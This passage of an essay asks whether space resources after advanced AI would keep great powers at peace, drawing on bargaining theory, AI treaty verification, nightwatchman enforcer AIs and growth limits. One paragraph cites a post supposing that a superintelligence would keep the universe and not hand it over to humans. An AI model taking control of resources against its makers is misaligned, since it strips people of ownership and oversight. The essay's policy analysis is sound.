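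Andersen and colleagues note that Norway, Qatar and Gabon have a lot of oil but have had no civil conflict for 40 years. This shows that a valuable resource need not cause fighting, though these countries also differ from Iraq and Nigeria in many ways that have little to do with where their oil is.

### Whether growth changes how people think

Zubrin argued that people fight because they believe one group can gain only at another's expense. If growing up with plenty makes this belief less common, abundance could reduce conflict even where there is something valuable to seize. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, asked 20,400 people in the United States whether gains for some tend to come at the expense of others in trade between countries and between citizens and non-citizens, ethnic groups, and rich and poor. People who saw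 one of these as zero-sum tended to see the others that way too.

People whose families had moved up over the generations, even as far back as their great-grandparents' time, were less likely to think in zero-sum terms. This supports Zubrin less than it seems to, because the survey measured how a family ranked against other households of its day. Not everyone can move up a ranking, so the finding doesn't show what happens when everybody gets richer together.

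A second set of results is more relevant. Chinoy and colleagues also used a survey in which about 192,000 people in 72 countries placed themselves on a scale between the view that "people can only get rich at the expense of others" and the view that wealth can grow enough for everyone. People were less zero-sum if their country's economy had grown quickly during the first 20 years of their lives, even after allowing for age, country and birth year. The same pattern appears in the United States, where older people, who grew up when the incomes of the poorer half of the population were rising fast, are less zero-sum than younger people, who grew up after that growth had slowed sharply.

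So rapid growth probably makes people somewhat less inclined to see others' gains as their own losses. The effect seems to come from growth rather than wealth itself, because young Americans think in more zero-sum terms than their grandparents despite living in a richer country. Exploitation also has a long-lasting effect on this outlook. Black Americans whose ancestors were enslaved think in more zero-sum terms than other Black Americans, and Chinoy and colleagues observe that slavery really was zero-sum or worse. If a few powers seized most of space by force, the people who lost out might pass on the same outlook, however rich they became.

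The people in these surveys were not deciding whether to go to war, and the political effects of zero-sum thinking are mixed. People who think this way are more likely to want to restrict immigration, but also more likely to support taxing the rich to help the poor. A less zero-sum population might therefore be friendlier to foreigners but less supportive of redistribution.

### What resources in space resemble

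Coffee production discourages fighting because it depends on people's labor, and war takes them away from it. Oil is more likely to cause fighting because whoever seizes a well can sell the oil. At present, the space industry is more like coffee production. Satellites and rockets depend on thousands of skilled people, and an army that captured a launch site would struggle to run it without them.

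Self-replicating machines would make sunlight much more like oil. Once the collectors were built, very few people would earn wages from them, so very few would lose wages by fighting over them. The collectors might still resemble a commercial mine if nobody but their owners could operate them. Owners could try to ensure this by designing the machines to stop working when captured. That would protect the machines better than the sunlight, since a conqueror could put up new collectors.

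A more serious problem is that war can hardly damage a star, whereas it can burn a coffee harvest. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for dismantling Mercury, a victor could probably replace within a few decades whatever the war had destroyed, then use the star for billions of years. The losses from such a war would be small compared with the prize, as in the first row of the table based on Fearon's model, where the range of peaceful splits shrinks almost to nothing. Leaders who dislike risk would still have good reason to share, but for those with linear values the main deterrent would have to be what the war might do to them at home.

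Space is also like the sea in that only a few actors can get there. Guerrillas couldn't tap a power beam near Mercury the way they tap a pipeline in Colombia, so the new wealth would probably not pay for many rebellions. It would go to the powers that already had rockets, and each of them could reach what the others had built.

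## Whether a division of space could be agreed and kept

If two powers could each reach what the other had built, both would want some assurance that a treaty dividing space would last. On Earth, no court can force a great power to keep a treaty, and between stars, news of a violation would also take years to arrive. So each side would have to rely on either the other's promises or its own defences.

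### When one side expects to weaken

Fearon's commitment problem was that nobody can later hold a rising country to the promises it makes while it is weak. Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that rivals who know exactly how strong each side is can still go to war if the balance of power is about to shift quickly. The rising side can hand over only what it has now. If that doesn't make up for what the declining side will lose later, the declining side does better by fighting now.

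An invented example shows how a large future prize affects whether a division can be agreed and kept. A and B share an income of 10 today and another income later. A has a 50% chance of winning a war today but would have only a 10% chance later. The winner takes all the income from then on, and the war destroys a fifth of it.

| | Later income of 10 | Later income of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| What A can expect from war today | 8 | 404 |
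| The most B can give A today | 10 | 10 |
| The most A can count on keeping later | 2.8 | 280 |
| The most A can count on in peace | 12.8 | 290 |
| What A does | Keeps the peace | Attacks |

In the right-hand column, B could expect 720 from a later war and would accept nothing less, which leaves A with at most 280. Even if A also received all of today's income, it would do better to fight now. A prefers war whenever the later income is more than five times today's. This is a problem for the argument from abundance, because nearly all the wealth of space lies in the future and nobody could pay for a share of it out of the present economy.

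The example assumes linear values and a war that destroys fairly little. If the war destroyed more than about 28% of everything, A would keep the peace. So would an owner with logarithmic utility, who would much prefer a certain 290 to a gamble with an even chance of ending up with nothing.

Goldstein gives some real cases of this kind. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, and some scholars think the First World War began because Germany wanted to stop Russia from growing stronger. He adds that sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones, since they leave the weakening side less time to find allies or renegotiate. In the earlier example based on Davidson's analysis, country A's share of world output rose from 86% to 93% in a single year, which would be a very sudden shift.

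The United States and China might each have reason to fear that the other will grow stronger over the next decade. Forethought's November 2026 podcast episode discusses whether the United States could use its lead in rocket launches to lock rivals out of space, and whether a lead in space could offset China pulling ahead in industry on Earth. Rivals could respond to an American lockout with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. By Powell's logic, they would be most tempted to do this before the lockout was complete.

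Sometimes an agreement would itself change the balance of power. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights, which Israel captured in 1967. Whoever held the high ground would have a military advantage, so no division of it could leave both sides equally safe. The planet Mercury could be a far more extreme case. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right that its metal would allow exponential growth, a country that got a slightly larger share, or got its share slightly earlier, could soon be strong enough to take the rest. The two sides might have to mine Mercury together, or at least in small, matched steps.

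### Promises between machines

AI systems might be able to make credible promises that human leaders can't. Clifton's 2022 essay *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* considers AI systems with broadly human abilities or better. Such systems could exchange copies of themselves and examine them until each was satisfied about what the other would do. Two rivals could also build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty, then hand control to it. Powell's problem would not arise, because the successor would have no reason to break the treaty when one side became stronger.

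Copies could also help the two sides reveal their strength safely. A country may refuse to prove how strong it is because the proof would reveal a weakness. Clifton suggests that copies of each side's AI could inspect one another and report only what the parties need to reach a bargain. If the two sides were fighting over something indivisible, such as a holy site, they could draw lots and trust each other to accept the result, because each AI could bind itself in advance.

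Clifton still thinks that very capable AI systems could fight wars that left them all worse off. Designing a transparent successor may take time, and a side that stopped to do it could fall behind in a race. AI systems might also learn to start destructive conflicts before they learn to inspect each other. In the far future, finding out how willing a huge civilisation was to fight might require resource-intensive simulations of it.

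Reliable promises also carry a risk. If A irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets at least 60%, and B has already done the same without A knowing, neither can back down. Clifton suggests commitments with a fallback, so that clashing demands lead to another round of bargaining instead of a war. But more reliable promises could also increase the losses from conflict, at least until they became perfectly reliable, because actors have more reason to make threats when those threats are more believable.

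All this requires one side to understand the other's AI. Goldstein points out that developers train AI systems instead of writing out the systems' plans, so people have little insight into how these systems will pursue their goals, and the systems can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. A treaty over the solar system would be very unfamiliar, so rival governments would take a large risk if they gave control to a shared successor before they had much better ways of checking it.

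### Counting chips

A less ambitious approach is to inspect the hardware. In *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence and delay it until 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the deal is supposed to work even if both sides try to cheat. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments could track every new one. They would use customer records to trace existing chips, then move them to data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. A country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain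 a decisive advantage from them. Both countries would also raise the limit on AI capabilities at the same pace, which addresses Powell's problem by preventing a sudden shift in power.

The precedents for such deals are not very good. Astral Codex Ten notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the main treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons held for a few decades but lapsed in 2026. The plan is therefore designed to achieve the deal's purpose within a decade or two. A division of space would have to last much longer. Inspectors would also have to be in the asteroid belt from the start, because they would lose their main advantage once machines there could make their own chips.

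*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan mostly lets powerful countries see what others are doing before using their own power. A majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, would decide which ways of training AI are too dangerous. But countries normally sign agreements to limit what stronger ones can force on them. This is a serious problem if bargaining power is shifting, because the terms could change greatly without anyone breaking the deal.

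### Agreeing before anyone is ahead

Bostrom and colleagues wanted countries to promise to share before they knew who would win. In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of a Forethought paper, finm (2026) adds that this opportunity shrinks over time. Likewise, a homeowner can insure a house only before lightning strikes it. As it becomes clearer whether the United States or China will lead, the leader has less to gain from sharing, so in theory both should sign as soon as they can.

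The same reasoning applies to other kinds of uncertainty. Suppose one party badly wants resources if a particular moral view turns out to be correct, and cares much less about them otherwise. It could agree to give up its share if the view is wrong in return for a larger share if the view is right, with a trusted AI as the judge. But people might make enormous and permanent commitments before they understood them. finm therefore suggests a cap on how much of the future anyone can stake, and a way to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived when they were made.

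Commenters on the post proposed alternatives. One wanted the United States and China to build a single superintelligence together that represented both countries' values. That system would have no other party to break a promise to, though each country would have to trust the design before switching it on. Another thought that countries able to cooperate this well should instead agree not to build superintelligence until it was safe. A third suggested agreeing only on general principles of fair exchange and leaving the terms to wiser successors, though that would give each side less to hold the other to.

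Great powers have divided unknown territory quickly before. *Carving up the future* notes that within 15 months of Columbus's return from the Americas in March 1493, Spain and Portugal had negotiated a line dividing the non-Christian world between them. They had no maps, and Columbus believed he had reached Asia. Brazilians speak Portuguese today because of that line. But France, England and the Netherlands had not agreed to it and later founded their own colonies, and nobody consulted the people who already lived on the land being divided.

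Spain and Portugal also had trouble locating their line because sailors couldn't measure longitude reliably, and in the 1520s both claimed the Moluccas, the spice islands on the far side of the world. Goldstein cites the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that enemies find it easier to respect an obvious boundary, such as a coastline, than a line across open country. The gap between two stars would be a very obvious boundary. Inside the solar system, where planets and asteroids move relative to one another, the parties would probably have to divide objects or energy instead of regions.

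### Who would own the galaxies

The space governance supplement to *AI 2040* discusses who would own what after superintelligence, including how auctions could allocate galaxies. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project left this out of the main text because it might put off policymakers in Washington. In the scenario's epilogue, people receive claims to distant resources and can sell them, so those who were already wealthy can buy other people's galaxies, though everyone is still extremely rich by today's standards.

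Critics object that this would make present inequality permanent. Luxuries may soon stop mattering, but the energy in a galaxy also determines how long its owner can live, so someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. Inequality could also grow if people sold their claims. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies, but many sold theirs cheaply, and a few people soon controlled much of the economy. One proposed remedy is to ban such sales, though this would also block many of the moral trades that could make sharing attractive.

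Another option is to leave most of space unallocated and release it gradually. The supplement considers distributing 10% immediately, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. Each side would then have a reason to behave well to qualify for the next round, and later generations could correct mistakes. But each would also have a reason to gain power before the next round, or to make millions of copies of itself if shares went to individuals. A single permanent division would avoid these repeated contests but make the first one fiercer. The supplement warns that people who expect bargaining power to decide the shares will spend the crucial years competing for position when they should be reducing risks.

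Some people already take such claims seriously. *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, the founder of Situational Awareness, said he was saving money to buy galaxies. The post *On Owning Galaxies* calls the idea that AI shares will soon buy moons and galaxies a "huge lack of imagination". Its author doubts that a superintelligence able to keep the universe would hand it over to the less intelligent species that made it.

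A common reply is that AI may continue to do roughly what its developers train it to do, including obeying the law. Money and property could then survive because the companies and governments in charge would have little reason, and very little time, to replace them. This is possible, but it depends on solving the alignment problem (making AI reliably do what people intend) and on the people in charge choosing to respect other people's claims. An AI share might be worth a galaxy, but its owner could not take the galaxy by force if they refused to hand it over. Past changes in technology have often replaced old elites with new ones.

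### Holding a star against an attack

Promises would matter less if everyone could defend what they had. Defence dominance is a state of technology in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. We don't know whether it would exist between star systems, because it depends on weapons that nobody has built.

Distance favours the defender. An invader has to carry everything across several light-years and then slow down, while the defender has the whole output of a star at home. Fast ships are also vulnerable to dust. Hitting a single gram at half the speed of light would release as much energy as about 3,000 tonnes of TNT, so dust clouds might make an easily made shield. A swarm of separate solar collectors has no centre to capture, and defenders who were losing could destroy whatever the invader had come for.

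The same physics helps an attacker who only wants to destroy. A one-kilogram projectile at half the speed of light carries the energy of a 3-megaton bomb, and at 99% of the speed of light it carries about 130 megatons. A defender ten light-years away would have ten years' warning after seeing the launch of the slower projectile, but only 37 days' warning of the faster one. A planet can't be moved out of the way, and an attacker that owned a thousand stars could concentrate its forces on a single star.

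It may be hard to conquer a star system but fairly easy to wreck the planets in it. Neighbours might then deter one another much as nuclear powers do, but only if the victim or its allies survived an attack and could tell who had launched it. This would protect settlers from invasion but not from blackmail.

If defence dominated, a small share of space would be safe, as Drexler hopes. But first claims would then be very hard to reverse, so powers would have more reason to fight over them before the ships left. If attack dominated, no division would be final, and those who held star systems would have reason to strike first or accept a common ruler. Peace would therefore be easiest if the parties agreed on a division before the ships left and could defend it with few resources afterwards.

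### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that even perfect defences would leave serious dangers. Groups might still race wastefully to claim unoccupied space. A reckless civilisation might find a way to destroy everything around it, for example by triggering a change in the structure of space that spreads at the speed of light, if physics allows this. A cruel one could create suffering on an enormous scale behind defences that nobody could break. Each might be very unlikely in any one star system, but Forethought thinks that something like this would almost certainly happen somewhere across billions of galaxies.

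Its solution develops a passing suggestion in the *AI 2040* supplement. Every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI that enforced a short list of rules wherever the probe settled. The name comes from Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and their property and enforces contracts.

Forethought wants a local enforcer because distant punishment would be far too slow. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and each might then prefer to leave the punishment to someone else. Trade would have the same problem. Suppose Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agree to spend some of their resources on what the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl might not hear about it until two million years later, having kept his side of the deal in the meantime.

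The nightwatchman would prevent violations instead of punishing them. It would have to remain stronger than anyone else in the colony and monitor large factories and computers, and every probe that left would have to carry a copy of it. The colonists could otherwise govern themselves as they liked. They could also ask the nightwatchman to enforce contracts with people in other star systems, which would make it safe for Earl to trade with Andy.

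Forethought acknowledges that the nightwatchmen have large drawbacks. The rules might be bad and very hard to change, but if they were easy to change, someone might change them for bad reasons. If every nightwatchman had the same design, one bug could affect every colony. Using many designs would avoid this, but would make it more likely that at least one was flawed. Some people would also consider a future under permanent surveillance less worth having. Switching the nightwatchmen off once the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies too far apart to affect each other would partly address these problems, but would leave nobody to prevent cruelty within a galaxy.

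Forethought would probably oppose the proposal unless people could get strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only these narrow rules. Such guarantees would be very hard to get. On the low estimate of 10¹⁸ reachable stars, a design that failed in one star system in a billion would still fail in a billion systems. The proposal also comes too late to solve Powell's problem, because rivals would have to agree on the rules before any probes left, and a power about to dominate the others would have little reason to accept a nightwatchman it couldn't control.

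### Threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill are hopeful about trade between people with different values, but they warn that threats could undo the gains. Someone who knows what another party values also knows what that party would hate, and can demand resources in return for not creating it, even if they have no other reason to want it.

Suppose two societies each have resources worth 10 to them. One demands 4 from the other and threatens, if refused, to use 1 of its own on something the other considers as bad as losing 50. If the victim gives in, it has 6 left. Now suppose that one time in ten the victim refuses and the first society carries out its threat. On average, the victim ends up with 1.4, instead of the 10 it would have had if the two had never met. The society making the threats averages 13.5, so it has reason to continue. Together they average 14.9, down from 20 before they met.

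A society that cares about suffering anywhere in the universe is easier to threaten than one that cares only about its own territory. Extortion could therefore move resources towards less compassionate societies. Abundance would not prevent this, since richer parties could also make larger threats.

A firm policy of never paying would remove the reason to threaten, but only if others believed it. Clifton describes another idea, in which an AI treats threats to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as threats against what its owner values. An extortionist could then expect the same payment for making the harmless threat, and carrying it out if bargaining failed would do no real harm. This would not reduce the payments, however. A nightwatchman could help by banning the worst acts, though it would also need to recognise contracts signed under threat.

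### A few good sites on the Moon

All of this law is very new and mostly untested. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds the United States, Russia and China, bans countries from claiming territory in space. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon, and requires countries to open their lunar stations to each other's representatives on a reciprocal basis. But it has no court or police of its own, and any country can leave with a year's notice.

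The treaty does not settle whether someone who mines lunar ice owns it. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, hold that extracting resources does not in itself count as claiming territory. They also provide for "safety zones" around lunar operations, in which countries coordinate to avoid harmful interference. More than 60 countries have signed, but not China or Russia, which are leading a rival project to build a research station near the Moon's south pole by about 2035. China hopes to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030. A US executive order from December 2025 set a goal of returning Americans there by 2028 and starting a permanent outpost by 2030.

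Both sides are interested in the Moon's south pole because it has ice in permanently dark craters, close to a few ridges that are sunlit for most of the year. In *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (2016), Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski estimated that these sunlit areas cover only about one square kilometre of the Moon's roughly 38 million. They imagined a country placing a solar telescope on one of them and asking others to keep away to avoid disturbing it. The country would then control the area in practice without claiming to own it.

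In August 2025 NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, ordered the agency to speed up its plans for a nuclear reactor on the Moon. He warned that the first country to install one could declare a "keep-out zone" that would hamper the United States. China could fear the same from an American reactor. Neither country is short of rock or empty ground on the Moon, and both could build elsewhere at greater cost.

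Orbits around Earth are filling up too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Securing Space* (2025) counts more than 40,000 pieces of debris over 10 centimetres across, and warns that weapons used against satellites could add enough to make space unusable for everyone. The room elsewhere in space doesn't relieve this crowding, because satellites that watch or serve people on Earth have to stay near it.

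These disputes are small enough to settle by sharing power supplies, taking turns or publishing landing plans, and a war over a lunar ridge would destroy far more than the ridge is worth. Settling them would be a good opportunity for the United States and China to practise inspecting each other's bases. But even a square kilometre could be very hard to share if each country sees the first base as a step towards controlling everything beyond it.

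## How long abundance could last

A treaty that everyone kept would fix each party's share of space, but not how many people that share had to support or how much each person wanted. If either keeps growing by even 1% a year, the shares will eventually feel small again, probably much sooner than most people would guess.

### Growth against the speed of light

Demand for resources that grows 1% a year increases by a factor of 10²⁰, roughly the number of stars humanity could ever reach, in about 4,600 years. At 3% a year, this takes about 1,560 years. But light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so in either case even the fastest possible ships would have explored only a small part of one galaxy by then.

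The same calculation works for energy. Ord estimates that the Milky Way gives out 4 × 10³⁷ watts, and the whole reachable universe 4 × 10⁴⁶. The table shows how long humanity's energy use would take to reach each level if it grew steadily from today's 12 trillion watts.

| Source of energy | Multiple of present use | Years at 1% growth | Years at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 3 × 10¹³ | 3,100 | 1,050 |
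| The Milky Way | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5,700 | 1,900 |
| The reachable universe | 3 × 10³³ | 7,800 | 2,600 |

At 3% growth, using all the other stars in the reachable universe would postpone the limit by less than 1,600 years. Reaching half of the galaxies would take about 30 billion years, even at the speed of light.

Steady expansion can't keep up indefinitely with demand that grows by a constant percentage each year, because the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time. At that pace, the volume grows by about 3/t a year after t years, which is 3% after a century but only 0.3% after 1,000 years. Between year 1,000 and year 2,000, the volume grows eightfold, while demand growing at 1% a year increases about 21,000-fold. The volume available per unit of demand therefore falls to about 1/2,600 of its earlier level.

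Growth in resource use therefore has to slow at some point, but no one has to be poor as a result. If the population stayed at today's level, the Sun's output would give each person a quarter as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Economies can also grow by using resources better. Poverty would return if the population kept growing. If it grew by 1% a year and each person used as much power as people do today, humanity would need all of the Sun's output after 3,100 years, and no one would be richer than people are now.

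### Minds that can copy themselves

Birth rates have fallen in most rich countries, but the self-copying digital minds that Bostrom and colleagues warn about could still push growth that far. Suppose one mind in a million doubles its numbers every year and the rest never copy themselves. After 20 years, the copies and their originals make up half of the population, and after 30 years they outnumber everyone else by about a thousand to one. Rapid growth can therefore happen even if most minds don't want to multiply. Bostrom and colleagues expect evolution to have a similar but much slower effect on biological humans, by favouring people who respond to prosperity by having large families.

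Many rich countries let people have as many children as they like and help support children whose parents can't support them. Bostrom and colleagues argue that this system would quickly collapse if parents could create any number of children. Societies would have to restrict the creation of new minds or accept that vast numbers of them might get only what they needed to keep working, and that their owners might switch them off once they stopped being profitable. Bostrom and colleagues prefer restrictions. For example, people might have to set aside enough money to support a mind before creating it. Some minds could also be created without money set aside, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy. This limit would eventually become very strict in an economy that depended on reaching new stars.

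Population growth also affects agreements between rivals. If each power has a fixed territory, one that lets its population grow rapidly mostly impoverishes itself, although it may then want its neighbours' territory. If votes or shares of space go to individuals, people can take from everyone else by making copies of themselves. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a voter who creates a copy could split the vote with it, so their combined vote stays the same. The same rule could work for shares of space. But Bostrom and colleagues also note that if digital workers can earn enough to cover their own upkeep, only global coordination would keep living standards from falling to subsistence. A country that limited copying alone would presumably fall behind one that didn't.

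### Leaving most of the Solar System alone

Elvis and Milligan (2019) argue in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* that, as long as growth is exponential, humanity should use at most one-eighth of the exploitable planets, moons, asteroids and comets. One-eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is still more than a million times Earth's known reserves.

They chose an eighth because three more doublings would use up everything. Iron use has grown by about 3.5% a year since the early Industrial Revolution, doubling every 20 years. At that rate, a space economy would reach the one-eighth limit in about 400 years and use up the rest in another 60. The Kuiper Belt, a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, but it would add only about 60 years. The Oort cloud, a much more distant swarm of comets, would add about 80. Recycling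 would extend these times, although residents would object to having their habitats recycled.

Elvis and Milligan want to set the limit centuries in advance, because it is easier to agree on one before anybody has an interest in breaking it. They cite climate change as a discouraging example of starting late, and their reasoning seems right. But the reserve would be very tempting, because whoever broke the agreement first could take up to seven times as much as everyone else had used. Elvis and Milligan doubt that a central authority could control the whole Solar System and prefer negotiation between many parties, which leaves it unclear who would enforce the limit.

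### Burning the cosmic commons

Beyond the Solar System, settlers might use up resources just to reach the next star before anyone else. *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), models colonists who spread by sending out self-replicating probes. Hanson assumes nobody can enforce property rights in empty systems, so whoever arrives first owns them.

Suppose the colonies at the frontier can keep up with its advance and still grow in number. Some could give up part of that growth to travel faster, for example by leaving each system a little sooner. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new frontier. This continues until the frontier colonies have no growth left to give up. At that point, on average, only one of the seeds each colony launches survives to settle another system.

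In the model, colonists also have reason to put enormous resources into tougher seeds. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives the trip, halving the rate of loss along the way raises the chance of survival to its square root, one in a million. A colony should therefore be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed.

Selection favours colonists who value whatever keeps them at the frontier, even if the first settlers had quite different aims. *The Great Filter* describes the same pressure, under which colonists who travel slowly, linger or choose not to multiply become outnumbered. Hanson expects those who fall behind to keep their ancestors' values and hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. Much of the matter would therefore remain, with few colonists staying to use it. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the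 kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

Hanson acknowledges that his model leaves out property rights and coordination, and his result depends heavily on their absence. If every probe carried a nightwatchman that respected earlier claims, there would be much less reason to race. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, doubts that a race would waste much. Hanson's settlers make many short hops, which gives selection many generations to act on, whereas probes sent directly to distant galaxies would need only a few generations.

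Speed also brings quickly diminishing returns. If settlers turn a fraction f of their material into probes and convert the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, the probes' speed as a fraction of the speed of light is

v = √(1 − f²)

Using half of the material as fuel gives 87% of the speed of light, and using nine-tenths gives 99.5%. Dust and radiation may make going any faster too dangerous. Sandberg concludes that the resources used for speed would be very small compared with the space the probes could reach.

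I see no physical reason why settlers must use only one of these methods, so how much they would waste depends partly on whether long jumps are practical.

### Rivals who like the race

If all the settlers in Hanson's model would rather go slower, they could gain from an agreement to do so. In a July 2025 talk on whether good values can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes this kind of race from the harder problem of agents that might have "locust-like" values and simply want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Nobody could offer it a better deal in return for stopping, because it wants to burn the galaxy.

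A common reply is that people with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals and behave differently only once they have the resources. Someone who wants happy lives and someone who wants paperclips could settle galaxies in the same way. Carlsmith thinks this may fail against "locusts", rivals that burn up galaxies to spread faster, because people who want to use a galaxy for something else can't burn it first. Copying may also fail if people with good values refuse to lie, have to protect fragile humans, or stop to think while their rivals keep expanding.

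The obvious remedy is to prevent locust-like agents from arising or becoming powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need a lot of this, but he finds it frightening, since a government strong enough to do it could also be oppressive or stop all further progress. He adds that a world of locusts might still have some value, because they would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and fight each other, and consciousness may come with such intelligence.

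A commenter on the talk was less worried, putting the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%. On that estimate, unrestrained locusts would destroy only about a fifth of the future's value in expectation. The estimate is an intuition and covers only locust-like agents. It also assumes that locusts wouldn't be much faster than others, since strong defences would protect any locusts that arrived first. Sandberg's formula gives some reason to expect that. But the same commenter thought a hasty race to launch probes might do comparable damage, because it would disadvantage people who wanted time to reflect.

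### What a year of waiting costs

Humanity as a whole would lose almost nothing by taking time to reflect. Ord calculates that the expansion of the universe carries about three galaxies out of reach every year, out of roughly 20 billion. That is about one part in five billion of the reachable volume. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02%, and one of a billion years about 20%. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) rejects a "grand strategy of haste" for this reason. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by more than one part in five billion.

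The loss may not be so small for a party that waits while its rival starts. Suppose two equal powers have space industries that would double every year, so a one-year head start would give either of them two-thirds of all resources. Suppose also that if both start now, their haste creates a 1% risk of a disaster that destroys everything. The table shows each power's expected share.

| | B waits a year | B starts now |
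|---|---|---|
| A waits a year | A 49.99999999%, B 49.99999999% | A 33%, B 67% |
| A starts now | A 67%, B 33% | A 49.5%, B 49.5% |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which starting now is defection. A power that waits alone loses more than a billion times as much as it would if both waited. A power with satiable values might still wait alone, since the third of the universe it would end up with would satisfy it almost as well as half, but only if it felt safe beside a rival twice its size.

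The pressure to hurry would be greatest close to home, where industry can double quickly. Sandberg finds that on a journey of a billion light-years at close to the speed of light, a probe can make up for leaving a year later by travelling about one part in a billion faster. Waiting for better ships could therefore make sense even in a race. But he also finds that if two groups start together with equally good technology, the richer one can send slightly faster probes to every target and win them all. The poorer group's best hope may be to launch early and in secret, which gives the richer group a reason to watch it closely or offer it a share.

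### A period for making agreements

Abundance could be permanent if people limited their numbers and were content with what they had. Otherwise it would be temporary, and faster growth would shorten it. At 3% annual growth, economic output would double six times in about 140 years, which could end poverty. Energy use would double 45 times in about 1,050 years, at which point it would require the Sun's entire output. That leaves about 900 years in between. If both doubled every year, as some people expect after advanced AI, the gap would be only 39 years.

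Rivals who foresee the end of abundance may not behave as if resources were abundant. A power whose population is growing has a reason to claim stars it won't need for centuries, and to worry about a neighbour that does the same. A treaty that divided space but did not cover population growth would leave each side unsure how crowded the other would become. A rule on creating new minds may therefore matter as much for peace as the boundary does.

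Such a rule, like the division itself, would have to be in place before the ships leave. Sandberg warns that bad ground rules could lead to enormous waste, since nobody could enforce better ones later. Hanson (2008) likewise writes that our descendants will plunder or conserve their surroundings depending on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era".

Messages could still help long after that. Ord estimates that neighbouring groups of galaxies could exchange hundreds of messages and replies before the expansion of space separates them in about 150 billion years. From then on, no group could attack or help another. The Milky Way's descendants would have to live for trillions of years on the matter of about 55 galaxies, with no way to get more.
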